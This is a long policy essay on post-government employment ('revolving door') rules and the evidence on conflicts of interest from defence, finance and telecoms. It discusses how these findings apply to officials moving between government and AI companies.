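Britain's business appointment rules restrict the job itself, which most of the American rules do not. Former ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice or approval before taking a paid post within two years of leaving. The government may ask them to wait, and a former cabinet minister or permanent secretary (the civil servant who heads a department) normally waits at least three months. Driscoll joined OpenAI after about two months. The usual conditions forbid lobbying the government for two years, using privileged information, and advising the new employer on bids for government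 contracts, so they also restrict behind-the-scenes help.

However, breaking the rules carries no criminal penalty. Until 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered cases involving the most senior people and published its advice, but it could not fine anyone or block an appointment. Its chair, Eric Pickles, complained that it lacked enforcement powers.

Rishi Sunak's move to Anthropic was one of the committee's last cases. Sunak had been prime minister until July 2024 and had set up the government's AI Safety Institute in 2023, so he knew a great deal about British policy towards AI companies. In October 2025 the committee published its advice on his becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic and taking a similar role at Microsoft. It acknowledged a risk that the Anthropic appointment would appear to give the company unfair access to government. It did not object, but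 said he should not lobby the British government for Anthropic or advise the company on British government contracts until two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give the money to a charity that he and his wife had founded. An American president would have faced no equivalent limit, because section 207 covers the vice president but not the president.

The government closed the committee on 13 October 2025, within days of that advice. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, took over those of the most senior officials. Departments still handle the rest. The government also announced that it would ask former ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance pay, the first financial penalty for breaking them. The penalty is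 small compared with an AI company's salary, so it is a weak deterrent, and it does not apply to generals or intelligence chiefs.

The conditions on Sunak ended in July 2026, and he may now lobby the British government for Anthropic.

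## Conflicts of interest that outlast the job: evidence from defence, telecoms and finance

Cooling-off rules assume that a past job, or the hope of a future one, can bias an official's judgement. Economists and government auditors have tested this assumption in industries where people have moved between agencies and companies for decades. No comparable study of AI companies appears to exist, so the best evidence comes from research on arms makers, banks, rating agencies and broadcasters.

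### How a job can bend judgement

An official may do favours for a company in the hope that it will hire her, even without a deal, because she can guess what it would like. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former congressman, who said of credit analysts that criticising a firm and then hoping for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature".

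An official who sells access does so after she leaves, and she may have behaved perfectly in office. The company pays for her contacts, who return her calls and tell her what the agency is likely to want next. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* reports that former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, routinely help companies influence its rules and soften its penalties.

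A continuing financial stake gives an official a reason to favour a company she has left. She may still hold its shares, or it may owe her a bonus or a pension.

Officials can favour a former employer without any reward, because they share its outlook. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) gives the example of Gerald Cann, who ran undersea warfare work at the arms maker General Dynamics before he became an assistant secretary of the Navy. In that post he had to choose among three anti-submarine weapons, one of which he had developed at the company and could sincerely have preferred.

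The benign explanation is that companies pay former officials for expertise, and that officials who want such jobs work harder to show it. A government lawyer who hopes to defend banks one day has to prove she can win cases against them. Economists call this the "human capital" or "schooling" hypothesis. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, notes that scholars developed it partly because many studies had found no conclusive evidence that industry captures its regulators.

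These accounts predict different behaviour, so researchers can test them against one another:

| Account | While the official is in office | After she joins the company |
|---|---|---|
| Favours | She treats a likely employer gently, especially near the end of her service, and lenient officials get the jobs | Nothing in particular, since the company has already had its benefit |
| Access | No change | The company does better with her old agency until her contacts leave or forget her |
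| Financial stake | She favours companies in which she has an interest, and stops when she sells it | No change, unless her pay depends on the agency's decisions |
| Shared outlook | She favours her old employer or its whole industry, even with nothing to gain | She may take her old agency's side inside the company |
| Expertise | She does tougher or more accurate work, and the best officials get the jobs | The company gets better at whatever she knows about |

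A former official's connections and expertise are hard to separate, because both should help the company deal with the agency. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) argue that lobbying federal agencies is hard to learn, so groups that hire former agency staff gain knowledge and connections together. The two are easier to separate among congressional lobbyists. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so the lost revenue was probably payment for the connection.

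### Defence

In the autumn of 2002 Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job with Boeing while she was also negotiating with the company over a lease of 100 tanker aircraft. She retired that November and joined Boeing in January 2003 as a deputy head of its missile defence business. According to Jablonski, in *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, she later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift to Boeing" and to win the company's goodwill. She also gave Boeing what she believed was a rival's confidential pricing data. Boeing already employed her daughter and son-in-law, which she said had influenced her decisions.

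In April 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate section 208 of the criminal code, which, unlike a cooling-off rule, applies to serving officials. It forbids them to take part in matters affecting their own financial interests, including the interests of a company with which they are discussing a job. She had not yet admitted to favouring Boeing. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004) records that she gave investigators false information in two interviews and acknowledged the favours only afterwards. In October 2004 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison and fined her $5,000. Michael Sears, the Boeing finance chief who had helped arrange her job, received four months and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

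In letters asking the court for leniency, high-ranking officials praised Darleen Druyun's innovative management of deals that she then admitted had favoured Boeing, according to Government Executive's *Air Force acquisition chief won support of ex-colleagues before sentencing* (2004). Her colleagues had seen nothing wrong, and without her confession a generous price would have looked like a judgement call. The case proves that such favours happen and that experienced people can miss them, but not how common they are.

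For *Defense Contracting* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, matched Pentagon personnel records with tax data for 52 large contractors to measure how many officials moved to them. In 2006 these companies employed 2,435 former generals, admirals, senior executives and procurement staff whom they had hired since 2004. That was roughly 7% of the 35,000 or so people who had left such Pentagon jobs since January 2001. Seven of the companies employed about 65% of the 2,435.

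The auditors then examined the work histories of a random sample and estimated that at least 422 people could have been working on contracts that their former agency, office or command was responsible for, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen in government. The cooling-off rules allow much of this work, and the contractors gave a justification for each case in the sample, so the estimates are not counts of violations. They are also minimums, because GAO drew its sample from the 1,263 people the contractors themselves had identified, only about half of those in the tax records.

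GAO's update, *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 such people in 2019. The auditors had changed the categories and the list of companies, so the two totals don't show a trend. The contractors also employed more than 35,000 other people who had left the Pentagon in the previous six years, about twenty for every senior or procurement official. Most of the law described so far concerns the senior and procurement officials.

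GAO counted people but did not examine whether their employers gained. Luechinger and Moser studied that question using share prices. They collected every Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointment across six administrations, from George H. W. Bush's to Obama's, a total of 383 people. They identified those who had worked for a listed company, or sat on its board, within two years of government service. For each announcement, they compared the company's share price that day with the price predicted from the market's overall movement.

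Luechinger and Moser found that when the government appointed someone with ties to a company, the company's shares rose by an average of 0.82% more than expected, or about $80 million for a company worth $10 billion. When a company hired someone who had left the Pentagon, its shares rose by 0.79%, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Each figure rests on 85 observations involving fewer than 60 people. The rise was larger for top posts, for former board members and for news that investors had not fully anticipated. They concluded that conflicts of interest matter even in a country with strong institutions.

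The first result is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest. When a company hires a retired general, its shares may rise because investors value his expertise. But investors also valued companies more highly when they lost an executive's expertise to the Pentagon. The result held after the economists adjusted for the company's industry, so a general hope that the Pentagon would treat arms makers well doesn't explain it. The appointees' own shares probably don't explain it either, since a Senate rule required them to sell holdings in companies with defence contracts. Investors may instead have expected better treatment because the appointees shared the company's outlook, felt grateful to it or hoped to return. The blogger Kwak (2012) concluded that industry experts may well bring useful skills to government, but that the public is not the only one to benefit.

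Share prices reflect what investors expect, though, and investors can be wrong about what officials will do. Other studies of American politicians have produced conflicting results. Luechinger and Moser cite one that found no reaction to important news about Vice President Dick Cheney among companies with ties to him, and another that found large gains among companies close to Timothy Geithner when he became Treasury secretary during the 2008 crisis. In *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, Koch, Luechinger and Moser later studied cabinet choices by Trump and Biden, using prediction markets to allow for what investors already expected. The companies of successful nominees gained strongly and those of the runners-up fell modestly, so investors seem to have valued the appointments themselves.

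*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) is the most useful study of agencies as customers. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018, and matched them with contracts from 187 agencies. The Defense Department was the most common source of people who moved directly, meaning within two years of leaving government. Half of the direct movers started their new jobs within about five weeks.

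Emery and Faccio compared each company's record with each agency from year to year, controlling for changes that affected the whole company or the agency's dealings with the whole industry. After a direct hire, the company's chance of winning a contract from that person's old agency in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. They found no increase when the person had left the agency more than two years before being hired. But people in that group had typically been out of government for 14 years, so the result does not show how quickly the advantage fades.

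They also found costs to the government. After hiring former agency staff, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. These effects were concentrated in simpler contracts, which should need the least renegotiation.

Emery and Faccio interpret the evidence as support for the "knowledge" hypothesis, because the benefits mostly came after the hire rather than before it as a reward for favours. Their term covers personal connections as well as technical knowledge, though, so the result cannot separate access from expertise. They also found a 75% higher chance of a contract in the year before the hire, about as large as the increase afterwards, but describe the evidence for it as limited. The earlier increase might reflect favours, but it was no stronger among presidential appointees, who had the most power to grant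 them. The simplest explanation is that a company planning more business with an agency bids for its contracts and hires its people at about the same time. If so, the former official may not cause much of the growth. Such planning is a less convincing explanation for the extra cost of renegotiation.

### Finance

Court records and credit ratings let researchers see what people did before they left a post, which Pentagon data rarely allow. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had gone to private law firms and 37 elsewhere. If the lawyers had been doing favours, those who left for law firms should have been softer in court. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether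 criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

Lawyers who left the SEC had been no softer in enforcement than those who stayed. They had collected larger damages in the cases that produced any, and their results were otherwise similar. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been the toughest. Lawyers who went to a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had collected 28% more in damages than those who went to a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive, though this last result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers read this as evidence for the expertise account.

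However, the researchers found weaker enforcement on some measures when lawyers bound for these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Connections should be worth most in those settings. Talent might also explain part of the main result, since the best lawyers may both win more cases and receive better offers, but the result held after the researchers controlled for education and experience.

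A larger limitation is that the researchers could see only cases the SEC had filed. The easiest favour is to drop an investigation, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but took no action against. As an indirect check, they looked at prominent cases that the SEC could hardly have ignored, and found no sign of leniency there either. Michael Smallberg of POGO told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings, but that his organisation had seen contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

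Banking regulators show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, other federal banking agencies or state regulators over 25 years. They compared when people left with how strict enforcement was in each state. More regulators left when enforcement was strict. If the favours account were right, fewer would have left for banks at those times, because strict regulators make enemies. More people also joined the agencies when enforcement was strict, as if they expected the experience to be valuable later.

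Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". It compares whole states and years, so it cannot detect one examiner going easy on one bank. Periods of strict enforcement also create compliance jobs at banks, which would attract regulators however they had behaved. The expertise account also allows for a different harm. If companies pay for knowledge of complicated rules, regulators gain from making the rules needlessly complicated, rather than from being lenient. The agencies also had more trouble keeping staff. According to the CVs, 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did, and the better educated left sooner.

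Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) covers financial companies from 2001 to 2015. Of the 994 listed firms in its sample, 31% had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. When a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose 0.6% relative to its industry, or 0.8% if the person was joining the board or becoming one of the top three executives. Shares did not rise in this way after other changes among the top three executives.

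That 0.8% is almost exactly what Luechinger and Moser found for companies hiring former Pentagon appointees, yet the two pairs of economists drew opposite conclusions. Share prices alone can't show which conclusion is right, but Shive and Forster had other evidence. In the quarter after the hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of its average. The firms also borrowed less and paid smaller dividends. None of this happened when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster concluded that firms mostly hire former regulators to manage risk better, perhaps because the regulator has told them to. They found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. Because they could see only public enforcement, they claimed only that any trading of favours "is not flagrant".

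The strongest statistical evidence of favours to future employers comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia's *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with ratings of the same companies by other agencies, whose analysts had no such job in view. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not the ratings of other firms they covered. Judged against market measures of credit quality, the inflated ratings had also become less informative. The economists concluded that individual analysts' conflicts of interest distort credit ratings.

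Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found nearly the opposite on average. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, to their ratings of securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans). Investment banks more often hired the accurate analysts, and accuracy improved when the chance of a bank job rose. But she also found that analysts' ratings of their future employer's securities began to deteriorate during their last year at Moody's, ProMarket reported. Emery and Faccio add that leniency towards a particular bank made a job at that bank more likely.

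The two studies are compatible, because the hope of a good career improves an analyst's work in general, while the prospect of a job at one known company biases her judgement of that company. Patent examiners fit the same pattern. Emery and Faccio cite a 2018 study by Tabakovic and Wollmann, which found that examiners were more likely to end up at firms to which they had granted more patents. An overall average, such as the one for SEC lawyers, can therefore look healthy even when a few decisions about particular companies are biased.

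### Telecoms

The evidence on telecoms is thinner. Most of it concerns the five commissioners who run the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, telephones, cable and parts of the internet. With only five posts, there are very few job moves to study.

The most famous of these moves is Meredith Attwell Baker's. In January 2011 she was in the majority when the FCC voted four to one to approve the cable company Comcast's takeover of the broadcaster NBCUniversal. In May she announced that she was leaving to run government affairs in Washington for the merged business. She said that nobody at either company had approached her about a job before mid-April, and that she had followed the ethics rules. An ethics pledge required by the Obama administration barred her from lobbying the FCC for two years, but she could lobby Congress immediately.

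The sequence resembles Druyun's, but nobody has produced evidence of a favour. Baker was a Republican commissioner who generally favoured lighter regulation, and she would very likely have voted for the merger without the prospect of a job. Critics could equally say that Comcast hired her because it could rely on her to think that way, which would be a shared outlook rather than a bargain. Her vote alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The job was in government affairs, so whatever Comcast thought of her vote, it was paying at least partly for access.

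Two older studies tried to separate the explanations by examining commissioners' votes over many years. Gormley found in 1979 that commissioners who had come from broadcasting tended to support the industry. Cohen, in 1986, looked at the jobs commissioners held both before and after their terms. Emery and Faccio say he found that an industry background made little difference, but deHaan and colleagues say he found that it made commissioners more supportive. Lucca and colleagues report that commissioners who later worked in the industry shifted their votes towards it in their final year, much as Moody's analysts softened towards their future employers. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó pointed out in 2006 that the two studies cannot easily separate the effect of a commissioner's career from that of party, a problem that also complicates Baker's vote.

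More recent work examines commissioners' public statements rather than their votes. Popiel (2020), as summarised by NewsLab, found that commissioners who had passed through the revolving door emphasised different topics, and concluded that industry influences the agency's agenda this way. Public statements are a sensible place to look for a shared outlook, but they don't show how commissioners decide.

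This research largely leaves out the FCC's ordinary staff. *Career builder* (2007), a trade-press report in RCR Wireless, described the commission as a fertile training ground for lobbyists, based on a campaign group's database of such careers. The report is evidence that people moved from the commission into lobbying, but it doesn't measure the effect. The studies also don't cover the telephone companies' long cooperation with the NSA, the closest parallel to AI companies' relationship with security agencies, because the FCC had no part in running it.

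### Which findings apply to AI companies

The evidence on contracts applies best to AI companies, because the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Department deal with them mainly as customers. By Emery and Faccio's definition, both Nakasone and Driscoll made direct moves to OpenAI. The company won its 2025 Pentagon agreement a year after Nakasone joined the board, which fits the pattern of contracts following a hire. But Responsible Statecraft noted that OpenAI had removed its ban on military uses from its website early in 2024, months before he arrived. The company was already moving towards defence work, and that plan could explain both the appointment and the contract. Auditors would learn more by checking whether AI companies' contracts become more expensive after signing, because Emery and Faccio found cost increases there that a company's planning does not easily explain.

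The reassuring results about SEC lawyers and banking regulators carry over poorly to security agencies. They depend on future employers seeing how tough an official is, and a court case against a large company shows a lawyer's skill in public. When an NSA official drives a hard bargain over a classified system, only the company across the table and a few colleagues know, and the company may not value her for it. Expertise probably does explain most of the hiring for counterintelligence, where AI companies need people who can catch spies whether or not an agency buys anything. But it gives much less reason to think that the hope of such a job makes officials bargain harder.

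Government evaluators are in a position more like that of rating analysts. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test the models of a handful of companies, which are also the testers' natural next employers. Studies of rating agencies suggest that most evaluators would do careful work, partly to impress the industry, and that the risk lies in judgements about a particular company shortly before an evaluator joins it. No public evidence suggests that any evaluator has skewed a result in this way. Cornaggia and her co-authors also supply a way to check. When the American and British bodies test the same model, each result can serve as a benchmark for the other, provided they reach their findings separately.

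The evidence is weakest on financial stakes and shared outlook, although it matters most for people who move from an AI company into government. Investors expected companies to gain when their people joined the Pentagon. But in a smaller set of 195 observations, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. Those lawyers had given up a salary, whereas people who leave AI companies may keep shares whose value depends on government decisions, so the SEC result gives little reassurance about them.

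Secrecy makes these conflicts of interest harder to study in the intelligence agencies. Emery and Faccio relied on public records of careers and contracts, which omit classified contracts. GAO needed tax records to discover that contractors had missed nearly half of the relevant former officials on their payrolls. AI companies may keep even poorer records, since GAO found in 2021 that contractors selling commercial products reported fewer practices for following the post-employment rules than weapons makers did. A lack of known favours in intelligence contracting is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred. Druyun's colleagues praised her contracts even though they could read them, and hardly anyone can read the NSA's. No outside researcher could repeat GAO's count for the intelligence agencies, but an inspector general with access to personnel files, tax records and classified contracts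 could.

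## What happens when a cooling-off period is imposed

A cooling-off period can affect people at three points in a career. It may delay a former official's move into industry, or at least her use of old contacts. It may change her decisions while she is still in office, because a future job is worth less to her if the rule limits what she can do in it. It may also discourage people from joining the government at all. Simple comparisons between officials with and without such a rule are unreliable because governments often adopt rules where they already see a problem. The most useful studies rely on a change in the law or a pay threshold above which a rule applies.

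### Moves and contacts

Most American rules restrict former officials' contacts with government rather than the jobs they can take, so they rarely delay a move. Heidi Grant, a senior Pentagon official, was in talks with Boeing by July 2021 and moved there one day after leaving her post, according to POGO's *The Pentagon's Revolving Door Keeps Spinning*. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* concluded in 1990 that the law at the time kept few Pentagon staff from taking jobs with contractors.

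Lobbying is a better test because contacting officials is the job itself. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (2026), Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues studied US state legislatures, which adopted revolving-door laws at different times. By March 2025, 39 states had one, the researchers wrote in a brief for the Cato Institute. After a state adopted a law, the chance that a former legislator registered as a lobbyist within two years fell from 9.4% to about 4%. But a ban of a year or two will reduce lobbying in those years almost by definition if people obey it, so the drop doesn't show whether legislators become lobbyists later. A 2020 study by Strickland found that longer bans on state lawmakers did not significantly reduce the share who became lobbyists, according to Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023).

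Employers can also hire someone the rule does not cover. In 2007 Congress barred former staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their old employers for a year. Cain and Drutman found that fewer of these people then became lobbyists, and that demand for staff outside the ban rose by about as much. *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching's study of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016, found that salaries clustered below the 75% line once the ban depended on it. Staff who stayed below the line were more likely to become lobbyists, and brought in more revenue when they started.

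Kalmenovitz and his co-authors found the same behaviour in the executive branch. The one-year ban in section 207(c) covers civilian officials whose basic pay reaches 86.5% of a top government salary, a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. The economists obtained nearly 22 million yearly pay records for 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they estimated a smooth curve showing how many people would earn each salary if the threshold did not exist, allowing for the natural clusters at the top of pay grades. They then looked for more people than estimated just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

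This pattern appeared in 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, but not at the FBI or the Department of Energy. In the 33 agencies, people were willing to give up as much as $6,400 a year on average to stay under the line, mostly by passing up promotions and pay rises. They were also more likely than similar colleagues to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to register as lobbyists.

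Two checks make the result convincing. When the economists repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster. The SEC, whose staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014, showed a cluster only after the exemption ended.

The study's best-known figure, a 49% response to the ban, describes only staff in these agencies who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the pay threshold. It is the share of people missing from the pay range just above that threshold. Only 4.3% of employees in the 33 agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. An earlier draft, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), covered 13 agencies and put the response at 32%.

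The Commerce Department is among the 33, but the records end before it set up the centre that now tests AI models. A well-paid evaluator there could avoid the cooling-off period by refusing a pay rise, and could then lobby her old colleagues for an AI company the week after she left. Generals cannot avoid it this way because section 207(c) covers them by rank rather than pay.

### Decisions in office

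If officials go easy on companies that might later hire them, a rule that makes those jobs less valuable should make the officials stricter. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) tested this on the state commissioners who set electricity prices. States adopted revolving-door laws in different years between 1960 and 1996, so the study could compare prices in states that had just adopted one with prices in states that had not. The laws covered state employees in general and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so concern about electricity bills probably did not prompt them.

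On average, the laws had no detectable effect on any price. When Law and Long estimated each year separately, they found that industrial customers paid 5 to 9% less in the first four years, after which the effect disappeared. Households and commercial customers did not benefit. Law and Long suggest that industrial customers benefited because they were well organised and could still hire former commissioners. The effect probably faded because utilities had to recover rising costs and perhaps also found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions.

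Even the temporary 5 to 9% effect may be only partly due to the laws. In the same estimates, industrial prices were already 3 to 4% lower in each of the five years before a law passed, although those earlier gaps were not statistically significant.

In 2014, a rule change at the SEC extended the cooling-off ban to enforcement lawyers who earned above a threshold. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors followed about 600 enforcement lawyers who earned within $5,000 of that threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the change, lawyers just above and just below it brought cases at similar rates. Afterwards, those above it were much more likely to bring a case in a given year, and the gap between the groups widened by about 35 percentage points. The difference came from contested cases, which take more effort than settlements. The economists conclude that the hope of a job had made these lawyers lenient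 and that the ban reduced the temptation.

The figures also allow a less encouraging interpretation. In the simplest version of the estimate, lawyers above the salary line brought cases about as often as before, while those below it brought far fewer. Meanwhile, the share of lawyers just below the line had risen from 64% to 94%. The few who stayed above it were probably those least interested in leaving, so the ban may have separated them from colleagues who wanted to keep that option, without making anyone stricter. It may even have made the lawyers who avoided it more lenient, since they had given up salary to protect a future job and had more reason to please a prospective employer.

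Other studies of regulators had different results. deHaan and his colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private firms were no softer in court than those who stayed. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, traced senior federal regulators' careers from college onwards and found that those who had moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly than their peers. Neither study tested a cooling-off rule, but they suggest that industry experience and the hope of an industry job can have opposite effects on enforcement, so a rule that discourages both could prevent some good enforcement.

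Kalmenovitz and his co-authors also built a mathematical model to estimate what other rules would do:

| Change to the rule | Leniency | People willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the ban from one year to two | Falls 0.5% | Falls 0.13% |
| Abolish the ban | Rises 1.7% | Rises 0.18% |
| Double the expected cost to an official of being lenient, through closer monitoring | Falls 50% | Falls 4.1% |

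They infer that agencies would do better to monitor staff than to lengthen the ban. That may be true, but the 50% figure follows almost directly from the form of their model. In the model, an official's gain from leniency rises roughly in a straight line, while the cost rises with the square of leniency. If the gain per unit is *b* and the cost of leniency *l* is ½*γl*², the official becomes more lenient until *b* = *γl*, so *l* = *b*/*γ*. Doubling *γ* therefore halves *l* regardless of the pay records.

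The small effect of a longer ban also depends on the model's assumption that a one-year ban costs an official one year of her remaining private-sector earnings. For someone with thirty working years left, that is about 3%, and a second year adds another 3%. But a former official's contacts may be worth most in the first year or two, in which case the ban costs her more than the model assumes. The earlier draft put the effect of doubling the ban at 2%, four times the later figure.

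None of these studies tests whether a cooling-off rule changes how defence or intelligence officials bargain with contractors, and none covers European financial regulators. The SEC result is the closest these studies come to evidence about a Pentagon buyer who hopes to join OpenAI. It only weakly supports the idea that she would bargain harder because she would be barred from contacting her old office for a year.

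### Who stays away

The evidence that cooling-off rules discourage people from entering government is strongest for elected politicians. Fisman and colleagues found that after a state adopted such a law, about 0.14 fewer new candidates stood for each seat, roughly 15% of the average of 0.92. Sitting legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to seek re-election. Laws meant to slow departures from government therefore also reduced competition for seats. Fewer candidates need not mean worse ones, and state legislators may have quite different reasons for seeking office than cryptographers have for joining the NSA.

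Law and Long found the opposite effect on length of service. They traced 97 of the 129 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whom the law barred from working on their old cases had served about three years less than others, against an average of 6.6 years, and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. Their *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011) also found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise. The sample is small, and the comparison is between states rather than before and after a law, so other differences between the states may explain part of the gap.

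The two findings may reflect different kinds of rule. A ban that starts on the day a legislator leaves gives her a reason to postpone leaving. A commissioner has a reason to leave early if her ban is tied to particular cases, because it grows with every case she handles. Section 207 contains both kinds. An official who spends ten years buying AI systems for the Pentagon may end up with many contracts that she can never discuss with the government on a company's behalf.

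The model's estimate that a two-year ban would cut the supply of recruits to federal agencies by only 0.13% depends on an assumption about how job-seekers respond to pay. It also measures the number of recruits but not their ability. There is at least one contrary anecdote, a report cited by Law and Long that several lawyers resigned from New York's state government after it restricted their later jobs in 1987.

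The current American rules probably deter few AI engineers, because companies hire them for what they can build, and they can build it without contacting their old agency. An agency chief hired for introductions has more to lose. A waiting period before taking the job, such as British ministers may face, would deter engineers much more, because a year away from the newest models could damage their skills as well as their income.

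### Who checks

The Pentagon's system for advising officials before they move to contractors works fairly well. A 2008 law requires officials who held certain roles on large purchases to get a written ethics opinion before accepting pay from a contractor in their first two years after leaving the department. Contractors may not knowingly pay them without checking that they have one. In a sample covering three years, the department's Inspector General found that ethics staff issued 97% of these opinions within the 30 days allowed. But contractors told GAO in 2021 that some applicants arrived with generic opinions that did not address the job on offer, and that they sent those applicants back for better ones.

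Hardly anyone checks whether officials follow the post-employment rules after they move. No law requires contractors to keep track of the former officials they hire. Ten contractors gave GAO lists naming 816 former senior and procurement officials on their payrolls, but GAO found 1,149 by matching personnel and tax records. It could not reconcile the two figures, because the law restricts the use of tax data. The Pentagon's Inspector General does not count alleged or confirmed violations of the rules, and told GAO that it would be hard to separate them from other complaints, such as fraud.

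GAO knew of only "a handful" of reported violations by former Pentagon staff in the previous decade, although 100,660 senior and procurement officials had left between 2014 and 2019. In one case, a former Air Force captain sought government business for his new employer after being told not to in an ethics letter. In 2015 a court sentenced him to two consecutive three-year terms of probation. GAO's other example was a serving official who, in 2017, was working on a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract while seeking a job at Amazon, and made false statements about his talks with the company. The Inspector General later referred him for prosecution, but the Justice Department declined the case. There appears to be no public count of section 207 investigations or prosecutions across the whole government.

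Such a low number could mean that people obey the rules or that nobody catches them. Pentagon ethics officials told GAO that most big contractors take the rules seriously. The pay records offer some support, since officials who expected to break the ban without consequence would have little reason to give up thousands of dollars a year to avoid it. But the ban also covers phone calls and private conversations, which seldom leave a record that an investigator would find without a complaint. The lack of cases is therefore stronger evidence that open breaches, such as a banned general presenting a bid, are rare than that quiet ones are.

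Contractors bidding for Pentagon work must state that, to the best of their knowledge, the former officials who will work on the contract comply with section 207 and the Procurement Integrity Act, but the statement need not cover the lobbying ban in section 1045. GAO recommended that the Pentagon consider adding section 1045 to the statement, and in September 2021 the Pentagon opened a rule-making case to do so.

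Figures on waivers are just as scarce. The Office of Government Ethics may exempt groups of posts from the one-year ban when the ban would cause an agency undue hardship. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors report that the SEC was the only agency to receive such an exemption during the period they studied. That one exemption lasted more than ten years and covered lawyers who policed the whole American stock market. There appear to be no public figures on waivers of the ban on security work for foreign governments.

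### How long is long enough

Suppose that a former official's contacts lose half their value each year. After *t* years the share left is (½)*ᵗ*, which gives 50% after one year, 25% after two and about 6% after four. A one-year ban would then leave the company half of what it wanted, and a two-year ban a quarter. The rate of one half is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to follow, and the answer changes a great deal with other rates:

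| Assumed loss each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 4 years | Time until a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 1.7 years |
| Half | 50% | 25% | 6% | 3.3 years |
| A quarter | 75% | 56% | 32% | 8 years |
| A tenth | 90% | 81% | 66% | 22 years |

The best measurement of what a contact is worth shows a sudden drop rather than a steady decline. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists' revenue fell 24% all at once when the senator they had worked for left office, and fell further if the senator had sat on a powerful committee. The average loss was about $177,000 a year, and revenue had not recovered several years later, according to LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*.

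The contact was therefore valuable until the senator left, when its value dropped suddenly. The other 76% of the revenue must have come from things that survived the departure, such as other contacts, loyal clients and knowledge of how Congress works. The study does not measure how much a contact fades when both people stay where they are but stop talking, which is the effect a cooling-off period relies on. If Pentagon contacts behave the same way, a one-year ban achieves little while the official's old subordinates are still in their posts, and no ban is needed once they have gone.

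By that logic, a cooling-off period could last until the people a former official supervised have moved on, but she and her employer would have trouble knowing when it ended. A fixed period of two to four years applies the same idea more crudely. Emery and Faccio found that contracts rose only after companies hired officials who had recently left, which loosely fits this idea but does not show how fast the advantage fades.

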